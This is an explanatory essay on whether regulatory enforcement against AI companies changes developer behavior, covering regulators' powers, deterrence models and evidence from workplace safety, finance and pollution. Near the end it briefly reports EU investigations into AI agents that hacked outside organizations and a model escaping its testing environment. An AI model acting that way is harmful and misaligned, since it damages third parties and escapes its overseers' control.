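# Do High-Profile Enforcement Actions Against AI Companies Change Developer Behavior?

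## What counts as an enforcement action and as a change in behavior

An enforcement action is a step that a public authority takes against a named company under existing law, such as an investigation, suspension, order, settlement or fine. Since 2023, authorities in Europe, the United States, Britain and China have taken such steps against companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI), often announcing them in a press release on the first day. The immediate purpose is usually to stop a breach of the law. An action may also make the company and its competitors more careful later.

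Companies frequently alter a product within days or weeks of a regulator's announcement, but people disagree about how often the regulator caused the change. In April 2023, less than four weeks after Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, OpenAI added a switch that let users keep their conversations out of model training. CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Adds Ability to Turn Off Chat History* attributed the switch to pressure from privacy advocates and regulators. *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (Dastin and Tong, 2023) reported that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said it came from months of earlier work and not from the ban. The dates fit both accounts. It was also debatable how much had changed, since OpenAI still kept the conversations for 30 days to check for abuse and the switch did not affect older ones. No one could tell that spring whether the switch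 would survive the next redesign.

### The authorities and their powers

Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is one of the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. These authorities can order a company to change how it handles personal data or to stop handling it altogether, and they can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also issue interim orders, which take effect before the investigation ends, as the Garante did when it suspended ChatGPT. An interim order affects the company immediately, while a fine may come years later or not at all.

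The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC's summary of its powers lists injunctions, restitution for consumers and, in some instances, civil penalties. Cases can end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. According to a 2017 guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the terms tend to be milder than those a company would face after losing in court, partly because the FTC has limited resources.

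The FTC can also demand information for a general study. In September 2025 it sent such demands to seven companies about chatbots and children. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, noted that these demands allow broad research without a specific law enforcement action. They are borderline enforcement actions because the FTC named the companies and required answers but accused none of them of wrongdoing.

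A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue under the state's laws against unfair and deceptive practices. According to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), attorneys general now apply these laws to AI products, particularly when a company overstates what its product can do or exposes consumers to harm. The analysis treats Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, as a landmark.

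Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before reaching a final one. It can then order the company to take specific steps and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). For the most serious continuing breaches, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it.

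The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. Peers (2026), a law professor, describes the usual sequence as a request for information, a formal investigation, a preliminary finding, and then a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and an order to change practices. A company can avoid the fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. The threshold for banning a platform is very high. On 31 August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot under this regime (CNA, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026).

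The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can warn a generative AI provider, order corrections and suspend a service under rules in force since August 2023. China's personal information law also allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

### Deterrence and reputational loss

Specific deterrence is the effect of an enforcement action on the later conduct of the company it targets, and general deterrence is the effect on other companies. Either can occur without the other. A regulator may force one company to rewrite its privacy notice while every competitor changes nothing, or competitors may be deterred by an order that the target is fighting in court. Compliance with an order is weak evidence of specific deterrence, because the company has little choice. The company's conduct on its next product, which the order does not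 cover, is stronger evidence.

Reputational loss is the business, investment or staff that a company loses through bad publicity, not including fines or the cost of obeying an order. This loss is hard to attribute to enforcement because bad publicity often starts before the regulator acts. A customer who stopped using a chatbot because of earlier news coverage would have left even without an investigation.

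### Five levels of change

A company can respond to a regulator by editing a web page or by reorganizing how it builds models, and both would count as "changes". *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies, regulators and others did after 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. Some of its cases help illustrate a five-level scale of change, from shallowest to deepest.

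1. **Notices and paperwork.** The company changes what it tells users or files with authorities. TikTok, for instance, added a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained.
2. **User controls.** The company gives people a choice they did not have, such as ChatGPT's switch for chat history.
3. **Product availability.** The company withdraws a product or feature, or limits who can use it. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy after the 2023 order, as The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT maker to propose remedies over Italian ban* (2023) reported.
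4. **Training data or model outputs.** The company changes what goes into a model or what comes out. In one case companies removed personal images of Australian children from training data after it emerged that nobody had consented to their collection.
5. **Testing, staffing and release decisions.** The company changes how it decides that a system is fit for use. The nearest case concerns a user of AI, not a developer: the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required new privacy and oversight measures.

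A deeper change on this scale is not necessarily a better one. If the offense is a missing notice, adding the notice fixes it. But shallow compliance can also leave the underlying problem in place. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a New York City law that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audit results, but doesn't require them to correct any bias an audit finds.

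The counts suggest that public statements are far more common than changes to systems or content. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. Technical changes to a system's design appeared in about 11%, content removal or product recall in another 11%, and permanent discontinuation in 4%. A language model did most of the coding and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions, so small differences between the rarer categories mean little. Each type of action was also counted separately, so an investigation and a redesign in the same incident may not be cause and effect.

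Nearly all evidence on the subject is also limited by what outsiders can see. Anyone can read a new privacy notice or see that an app is no longer available in a country, and outsiders can probe a model's outputs with some effort. But almost nobody outside a company can see whether it has hired more testers or postponed a launch, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their news-based data may miss undisclosed internal changes. A record with few changes at the fifth level could therefore mean that such changes are rare or that companies don't disclose them.

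### Four tests for a claimed effect

How much credit an enforcement action deserves for a change in behavior depends on whether the change came after the action, whether it would have happened anyway, whether it lasted, and whether rivals also made it.

Timing can rule out some claims that an enforcement action caused a change. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* reports that, in the week before the FTC sent its demands about chatbots and children, Meta and OpenAI announced restrictions to stop their chatbots discussing suicide. The demands cannot have prompted those restrictions, though the expectation of an inquiry might have. The choice of starting date also matters. Ofcom opened its investigation into the social network X, over sexualized images from the chatbot Grok, on 12 January 2026, but it had contacted the company on 5 January and set a deadline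 of 9 January for an explanation. A change on 10 January would have come before the investigation opened but after Ofcom had begun to press the company.

Whether the change would have happened anyway is much harder to establish, because we can't observe what the company would have done without the regulator. The circumstances occasionally provide some evidence. During the same investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could, under specific conditions, still open pornographic material on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the flaw had no direct connection with the public reports about Grok, and that X fixed it immediately once Ofcom raised it. Private contact from Ofcom therefore explains the fix much better than publicity about Grok does. However, the fix was narrow and technical, and did not involve an AI model.

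In most claimed successes, the cause is less clear. In January 2026 Ofcom credited its enforcement with new age checks at pornography providers and with the adoption of software that recognizes known child abuse images. But the legal duty to protect children from pornography had taken effect only in July 2025, so some of those providers may have been obeying the new law rather than reacting to a fine. Regulators also have reason to take credit for such changes, and companies have reason to deny that a regulator pushed them.

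To tell whether a change lasted, someone has to check the product again months or years later. Xiao and colleagues found that it was often unclear whether a discontinued feature stayed retired, and in some cases a similar function may return in modified form. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated firms have an incentive to reduce their formal exposure rather than the harm itself, for example by moving a function to another jurisdiction or passing the risk to downstream users. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how often firms do this, but it means that checking the original feature may not be enough.

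*Italy's Data Protection Agency Lifts Ban on ChatGPT*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggested that OpenAI's concessions in Italy might become a template for other developers. Confirming that forecast would require evidence that competitors adopted similar measures before a regulator approached them, and for reasons other than a law that binds them all. Evidence on smaller developers is especially scarce. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, observes that little is known about how the platform's community is responding in practice to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

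### Confounders and selection

A confounder is anything besides the enforcement action that could have produced the change in behavior. Product plans already under way are one example, as in Murati's account of ChatGPT. Press coverage is another, and it seldom occurs without other pressure. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* recounts that after Ofcom opened its case on Grok, California and various other regulators started their own inquiries, and X announced new restrictions under the combined pressure. Those restrictions can't be attributed to any single authority. Private lawsuits can also be confounders. The mother of a boy who died by suicide had sued Character.AI before Pennsylvania acted, so a new safeguard at the company could be a response to either or both.

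New statutes make it especially hard to tell whether enforcement changed a developer's behavior, because lawmakers respond to the same scandals as regulators. While Ofcom was investigating X, the British government was already working to bring into force the offense of creating intimate images of this kind, a legal gap that Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* had described. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, effective 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In New York, a law signed by the governor on 28 October 2026 forbids companies from offering minors certain unsafe chatbot features, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reported.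 A developer that tightened its product that autumn may have been responding to an earlier investigation or preparing for one of these laws.

Regulators also do not choose their targets at random. Liguori and Foco (2023) write in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the Garante acted against ChatGPT "following vast media coverage". Ofcom cited widespread reports when it opened the Grok case. Some targets are obscure. Spain's authority fined the company Plastic Forte over facial recognition, and Sweden's fined the national police for using the face-search tool Clearview AI. But high-profile cases dominate the argument about deterrence, and databases built from news reports contain more of them.

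Studying high-profile cases probably exaggerates the effect of enforcement. A famous company has more customers to lose than an unknown one, so its quick response is weak evidence of how the unknown one would respond to the same order. And when a regulator steps in at the height of a scandal, the company already has its strongest reasons to change, so some improvement from that low point would be likely even without an order. The usual remedy is to compare the target with a similar company that faced no regulatory action, but such a company is hard to find because there are so few developers of this size and several are under investigation at once.

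### Privacy and consumer protection are not safety testing

Most actions against AI companies so far have relied on privacy or consumer protection law, including protections for children. These laws govern how a company uses personal data, what it claims about a product and what it exposes users to. In safety testing, by contrast, developers try to find out before release whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it might act outside human control.

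A developer's quick compliance with a data protection demand is weak evidence that it would comply with a demand for pre-release testing. Adding an opt-out form to satisfy the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, means giving up some training data, while holding back a new model until it passes a test may mean losing months of revenue and a lead over competitors.

Until recently, Europe had almost no enforcement of safety duties to study. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's announcement lists duties for the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand access to a model,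 require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU began with requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and training after hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August and adds that providers of the most advanced models got extra questions. A company can answer such a request fully without changing any of its tests. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*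 (2026) reported that it was legally unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

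## Models of when a penalty should change a company's conduct

The economic theory of deterrence treats obeying the law as a choice made by weighing gains and losses. Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder, and the reasoning applies easily to companies.

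Suppose an offense brings in income Y. With probability p the state convicts the offender and imposes a punishment worth f. The expected utility of the offense is then

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values a given sum. If the offender is indifferent to risk, punishment matters only through the product p × f, so a 10% chance of losing €100m deters exactly as much as the certainty of losing €10m. People who dislike risk worry more about the rare large loss, and people who enjoy risk worry less. Judges often believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, that belief can only be right if offenders tend to enjoy risk.

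Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. The cheapest way to deter people who are indifferent to risk would therefore be to catch very few and fine those few enormously. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so harsh. AI regulators also face legal ceilings on fines, such as 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR, so they can't always make up for a low chance of enforcement with a bigger fine.

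### The compliance inequality

A single inequality applies this reasoning to an AI company. Let c be the cost of compliance, including any revenue the company gives up. The company complies when

c < p × (qF + M + R).

Here p is the chance that a regulator acts, F is the fine, and q is the chance that the fine survives appeal and the regulator collects it. M is the loss from suspended market access, such as sales lost while an interim order keeps a product offline, and R is the reputational loss. Becker noted that his analysis could also cover arrests, detentions and trials that end without a conviction. M and R are the corporate equivalent, because a company can suffer both and still win its case.

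In this invented example, compliance would cost a company €10m, and there is a 30% chance that the regulator acts. If it does, it imposes a €15m fine, which the company has a 30% chance of ending up paying. Bad publicity costs the company nothing. The expected loss from the fine is 0.3 × 0.3 × €15m = €1.35m, so the company does not comply. It wouldn't comply even if the regulator were certain to act, because the expected loss would be only €4.5m. With a 30% chance of action, the fine would have to exceed about €111m to change the decision by itself. If action also brought a suspension that cost the company €40m in lost business, the expected loss would rise to 0.3 × (€4.5m + €40m) = €13.35m, and the company would comply.

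A reputational loss of €40m would have the same effect, but researchers have studied the size of such losses mostly in other industries.

The suspension in this example costs more than the fine, but it would deter more even if the two cost the same. This is because a company can appeal a fine and may never pay it, while customers who leave during a suspension do not automatically come back if a court annuls it two years later. With q at 30%, each euro of lost business therefore counts as much as €3.33 of fines, and a suspension that costs €15m deters as much as a €50m fine. Delay weakens the fine further. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, a €15m fine paid after five years costs about €9.3m in today's terms. How far this applies to real cases depends on how often courts annul fines or companies leave them unpaid.

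However, a suspension deters much less if the company can end it quickly by complying. Suppose the €40m represents ten months offline at €4m a month, but the company could fix the product and return after one month. If it ignores the law until the regulator acts, it faces a 30% chance of losing €4m in sales, paying €10m for compliance, and owing a fine with an expected cost of €4.5m. Those losses total €18.5m, so the expected cost of waiting is €5.55m, and the company has no financial reason to spend €10m on complying now. An interim order can therefore make its target fix a product quickly while giving competitors little reason to change anything before a regulator acts against them.

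The inequality also assumes that a company that complies will not face action. If the regulator might act anyway, the benefit of complying depends on how much it lowers the chance of action. If compliance lowers that chance from 30% to 10%, it saves an expected 0.2 × €44.5m = €8.9m, which is less than the €10m it costs. This could be a problem in high-profile enforcement, because a famous company gains less by complying to the extent that fame attracts regulators more than conduct does.

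### Redesign after a penalty

A company that receives a penalty can comply, pay, or change its product just enough that the regulator has to start again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, analyzes the third option as a repeated game. The regulator commits to a technology for detecting violations. The company chooses whether to engage in harmful conduct and, if the regulator detects and sanctions it, whether to pay for a redesign. The redesigned version still breaks the law, but in a form that the regulator has to detect afresh.

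Sanctions in the model have an upper limit. Given that limit, the game has three equilibria, or stable patterns in which neither side gains by changing its strategy:

- **Full compliance.** The company never starts the harmful conduct.
- **Harm until recognition.** The company profits from the conduct until the regulator catches it, and then stops.
- **Persistent redesign.** The company modifies the violation after every sanction and carries on.

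A simplified version with invented numbers shows when each pattern occurs. Suppose a harmful feature earns €2m a month, each sanction costs €12m and each redesign costs €3m. If the regulator needs less than 6 months to catch a violation, the company earns less than €12m before the sanction arrives, so it never starts. If the regulator needs between 6 and 7.5 months, the first violation is profitable, but a redesigned one is not, because the redesign and the second sanction cost €15m in total, so the company stops after the first sanction. If the regulator needs more than 7.5 months, every redesign is profitable and the company never stops.

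These numbers also show why extra monitoring can achieve nothing. If a regulator that takes ten months to catch each violation buys AI software that cuts this to eight, the company still earns €16m from each version at a cost of €15m, so it keeps going. The regulator now handles 1.5 cases a year instead of 1.2, but the public still suffers the harm every month. Only an investment that brings the time below 7.5 months changes the company's conduct. Jin and colleagues describe the result of an investment too small to reach such a threshold as congestion rather than deterrence. The number of enforcement actions can therefore grow without any reduction in harm.

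The company can also buy AI, and if that cuts the cost of a redesign from €3m to €1m, the regulator has to catch violations within 6.5 months to stop the cycle. Jin and colleagues also find in their model that cheaper redesign raises the investment a regulator needs for deterrence. They add that when staff have to review whatever the software flags, false alarms take up the same scarce hours as real violations. The software's false positive rate then matters as much as how many violations it catches.

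*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the argument to competition law and distinguishes detection from recognition. An agency may see what a pricing algorithm does without recognizing it as a familiar offense in a new technical form. The article predicts the same cat-and-mouse pattern in phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

There is evidence from outside technology that penalties provoke evasion. In *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) studied two ways of protecting the Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish: monitoring and penalizing vendors who sold it illegally, and discouraging consumers from buying it. Vendors tried to evade the ban. Evasion may well be easier in AI, because a developer can often change a product with a software update.

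How well the redesign model fits an AI case probably depends on what the regulator prohibits. If an order prohibits a particular feature, the company can replace it with another, but an order that prohibits an outcome, such as sexualized images of real people, leaves much less room for such a substitution. The model also assumes that the regulator can commit to a level of monitoring, but budgets and political priorities change.

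### When weak safety rules backfire

Often a developer trains a general-purpose AI model and a second company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak safety rule that binds only the second company can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The developer adds an amount x, the adapting company adds y, and the product's safety is x + y. Revenue also equals x + y, and the two companies share it. Each company's cost is the square of what it adds, so doubling an addition quadruples its cost. If they share revenue equally, the developer's payoff is (x + y)/2 − x² and the adapting company's is (x + y)/2 − y². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each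 company's payoff is 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the adapting company to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49, slightly below what the companies were already achieving, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the adapting company must reach 0.49 whatever level of safety it starts with. If the revenue split stays equal, the model's formulas imply that the developer stops investing in safety. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, while the adapting company makes the entire safety investment for a payoff of about 0.005. The product's safety falls to 0.49.

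That is a small drop, but weaker rules can cause larger ones. With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum of 0.4, for example, would lower it to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues also consider a case where the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, its payoff roughly doubles to 0.37, and safety again falls to 0.49.

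A minimum above the level that the companies would reach on their own cannot backfire. Minimums that bind both companies can do better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the adapting company 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to reach this outcome without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

These results concern safety standards, but whom regulators penalize could have a similar effect. If regulators mainly penalize companies that deploy AI, as the FTC did with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, developers may leave more of the safety work to their customers.

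### Fines and collective action

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found no backfiring in a model with one developer and several competing customers. In the paper's example, several travel agencies use the same language model for customer service. The developer first invests in safety training. Each agency then negotiates an access fee, optionally adds its own safety training, and competes for travelers. Only the agencies pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. The developer still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer model.

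The two models give different results on backfiring largely because they make different assumptions about how customers respond to a less safe model. Without a rule, the adapting company in Laufer and colleagues' model adds the same amount of safety regardless of the starting level, so any cut by the developer lowers the total. The travel agencies in the other model add whatever they need to reach a target, so they make up for a cut by the developer even without regulation. A minimum below their target therefore changes nothing, and one above it can only raise safety.

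Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether customers can do the developer's safety work for it. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it is much less able to find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Tsoy also leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis. Backfiring therefore remains possible for the risks that concern frontier safety regulators most.

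Fines increase safety investment in Tsoy's model, but with diminishing returns. The agencies' target is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)), where b is the accident cost that more training could avoid and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. Larger fines for accidents raise b, but if β is 1, doubling b raises the target by only about 41%. Fines also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI.

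A collective action problem can keep the developer's investment in safety too low. Its safety training benefits every agency, but it bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but the separate negotiations give them no way to do so. Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect on their own spending, generally pushing them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer, partly funded by taxes on the companies, might help.

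Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the developer would not change safety investment, because the developer would recover the money through higher access fees. Adding new liability for the developer has mixed effects, since it makes accidents more expensive but also leaves everyone with less profit to invest. If the model is right, which company in the chain receives a given fine matters less than one might expect. That conclusion assumes, among other simplifications, that the customers have similar businesses and that the AI model doesn't allow one of them to drive the others out of the market.

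### Imperfect enforcement

Both models of the supply chain assume perfect enforcement. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a company cannot sell a product below the minimum, and Tsoy assumes audits backed by fines large enough to deter every violation. In the compliance inequality, this is like setting p and q to 1 and F above c. It is probably the least realistic assumption in either model. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) concludes that US federal agencies lack the resources and legal authority to police the information economy adequately, and cannot see enough of companies' operations to detect harm from opaque algorithms. It proposes a new bureau to help agencies write and police orders requiring companies to redesign products.

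Weak enforcement could make backfiring either less likely or more damaging. A developer that expects its customers to ignore a safety rule has less reason to cut its own effort, because it can't count on them to make up the difference. But if a developer cuts its effort because it wrongly expects customers to comply, the product will be less safe than the model predicts. In the example with an equal split, the developer would contribute zero and a customer that ignored the rule would contribute only 0.25, making the product half as safe as with no rule.

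Successful enforcement can also reduce the chance of later action. *Both eyes open* (2023) models AI companies and regulators that can choose expensive, high-quality monitoring or a cheaper kind. Companies behave safely while a high-quality regulator is watching. A regulator that earns a bounty for each unsafe company it catches then has none to catch, so it switches to cheap monitoring, and the companies return to unsafe conduct. Public authorities do not respond to profit as these regulators do, but an authority that has to justify its budget with a list of cases might face a similar temptation.

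Companies also have to guess how likely a regulator is to act, and they can learn from what happens to others. In *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, Chen, Du and colleagues model a regulator that wants to appear strict and companies that test it by misbehaving. When the companies can observe each other's cases, enforcement against one can deter the others. But if the regulator cares a great deal about its reputation, letting companies see each other's cases encourages misconduct. One possible explanation is that a regulator that has proved its strictness on one company gains less from punishing the next. A competitor watching a famous case could then reasonably lower its estimate of p.

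## Studies of publicized penalties in other industries

The models do not settle whether a well-publicized penalty makes other companies more careful. Researchers have tested this outside AI, mostly in industries where regulators inspect many similar workplaces and record what they find.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States. In May 2009, its headquarters standardized its publicity policy, directing regional offices to issue a press release about any inspection that led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. An employer with a $41,000 penalty has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was more likely to publicize the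 first, so comparing the two is close to assigning publicity at random. OSHA did not announce the cutoff outside the agency, so employers had little reason to bargain for a penalty just below it.

Johnson looked mainly for general deterrence. He counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of the penalized one. A press release reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection, or 73%. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell, which suggests that employers were preventing injuries and not just correcting their paperwork. The reduction within 50 kilometers was smaller, about 0.7 violations per inspection. Johnson's appendix gives no clear sign that the effect faded over the three years.

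The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Regional offices did not apply the cutoff strictly, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.4 fewer violations near employers just above the cutoff than near those just below it. Johnson scaled up this difference to estimate the effect of a release, which also scaled up the margin of error. His standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, compared with an average of 2.3 violations.

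Another difficulty is that inspectors see only the workplaces they visit. If publicity prevented accidents at the most dangerous sites, inspectors would visit fewer of those sites, and the area would look safer than it was. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at neighboring workplaces fell by almost as much, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07).

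Johnson's best-known finding is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Earlier research found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. A press release can do more because it affects many workplaces at once. The number depends on how one adds up those effects, and Johnson gave a more conservative figure of "at least 40" in a 2017 draft. Even 40 would matter because OSHA and its state counterparts together inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016.

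After the press releases, inspectors found 0.22 fewer violations of the kinds described in the release and 0.22 fewer of all other kinds. The drop was proportionally larger for the kinds described, so employers may have reacted partly because the releases taught them what OSHA was looking for. That can't be the whole explanation, because employers would then have fixed mainly those kinds of violation.

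Johnson's preferred explanation is that employers feared their workers might quit or demand higher pay after reading about hazards at a similar workplace. A press release reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection where unions were strong but had no detectable effect where they were weak, whether he measured union strength by local membership or by state laws that limit union power. Places with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison around the cutoff. Employers may also have feared losing customers. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicized its violations.

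The evidence of specific deterrence was less robust. Inspectors later found fewer violations at the publicized workplaces themselves, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents.

Every employer near the cutoff received a penalty of roughly $40,000, whether or not OSHA publicized it. The study therefore measures what publicity adds to a fine, and does not test whether an agency can deter anyone by publicly naming a company it has not penalized.

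### Share prices and harm to customers

Researchers can use share prices to estimate R, the reputational loss in the compliance inequality. If news of a penalty lowers a company's market value by more than the penalty, the extra loss may occur because investors expect customers or lenders to treat the company worse.

The main difficulty is that investors often learn of an investigation long before they learn of the fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011. During that period, the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing about a case until they had finished it, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. From 341 cases, Armour and colleagues selected 40 that involved listed companies and had no earlier leak or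 other confounding news.

Over the three days around an announcement, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.68% after adjusting for market movements. Fines and compensation explained 0.27 percentage points of this, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41% of the company's value. That was about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together.

The average conceals a sharp difference between two kinds of misconduct:

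| Average, as % of company value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 | None detected |

Harm to customers included selling them unsuitable mortgage products, while harm to third parties, meaning people who do not trade with the company, included weak controls against money laundering. Customers have good reason to leave an insurer when they learn it has been misleading its clients, but they lose little by staying with a bank that has been careless about criminals' money. Fines in the third-party cases were larger on average, so smaller fines can't explain why share prices held up in those cases.

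Forty cases is a small sample. When Armour and colleagues added back the cases with leaks or confusing news, for a total of 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. The gap between the two kinds of harm remained in the same direction. They also found some evidence that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them.

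Research on pollution supports the distinction, since the victims of pollution are often neighbors rather than customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate reputational loss. Their sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases either.

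Johnson's results fit the same pattern, because workers deal with their employer every day and can leave or bargain. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties, because the market adds no penalty in those cases.

### How other plants respond to a pollution fine

A fine can deter other polluters if it convinces them that the regulator is serious. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges into rivers and other waters every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators imposed only 24 fines for excessive discharges, and the average fine was $48,000.

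Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds at mills across the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, so nearly all of the effect was general deterrence. The reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year and was no longer statistically significant. They detected no effect from formal orders and notices that carried no fine.

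Unlike OSHA's press releases, these fines did not follow a cutoff. A state that was becoming stricter might have fined one mill while pressing the others by telephone, and the fine would appear to have caused both effects. Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections and for lasting differences between mills, but could not control for every such form of pressure. The mills also reported their own discharges, though tests comparing months with and without an inspector present showed no sign of cheating.

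A fine can change what other managers believe only if they hear about it. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) chose eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, including one with a 41-month prison sentence, and telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and areas. Only 42% of the managers recognized the case they were asked about, although 89% could recall at least one fine against another company. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine gave about a tenth of the actual amount.

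In a survey by Thornton and colleagues, about 63% of managers said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. The most common response was to review existing programs (57%), while 32% had installed new equipment and 23% had altered the plant in some other way. These figures are self-reported and cover any penalty the managers had ever heard of. The researchers estimated that only 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case in the survey.

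Managers who saw a higher chance of detection and a fine were no more likely to have acted. This is hard to reconcile with Becker's theory, in which a penalty deters others by raising the expected cost of an offense. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most companies already intend to comply, and that news of a penalty reminds them to check their routines and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. But in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, environmental managers given hypothetical choices responded equally to the size of a fine and its likelihood, much as Becker's formula predicts for people indifferent to risk. Perhaps managers can weigh these numbers when given them, but seldom know them in practice.

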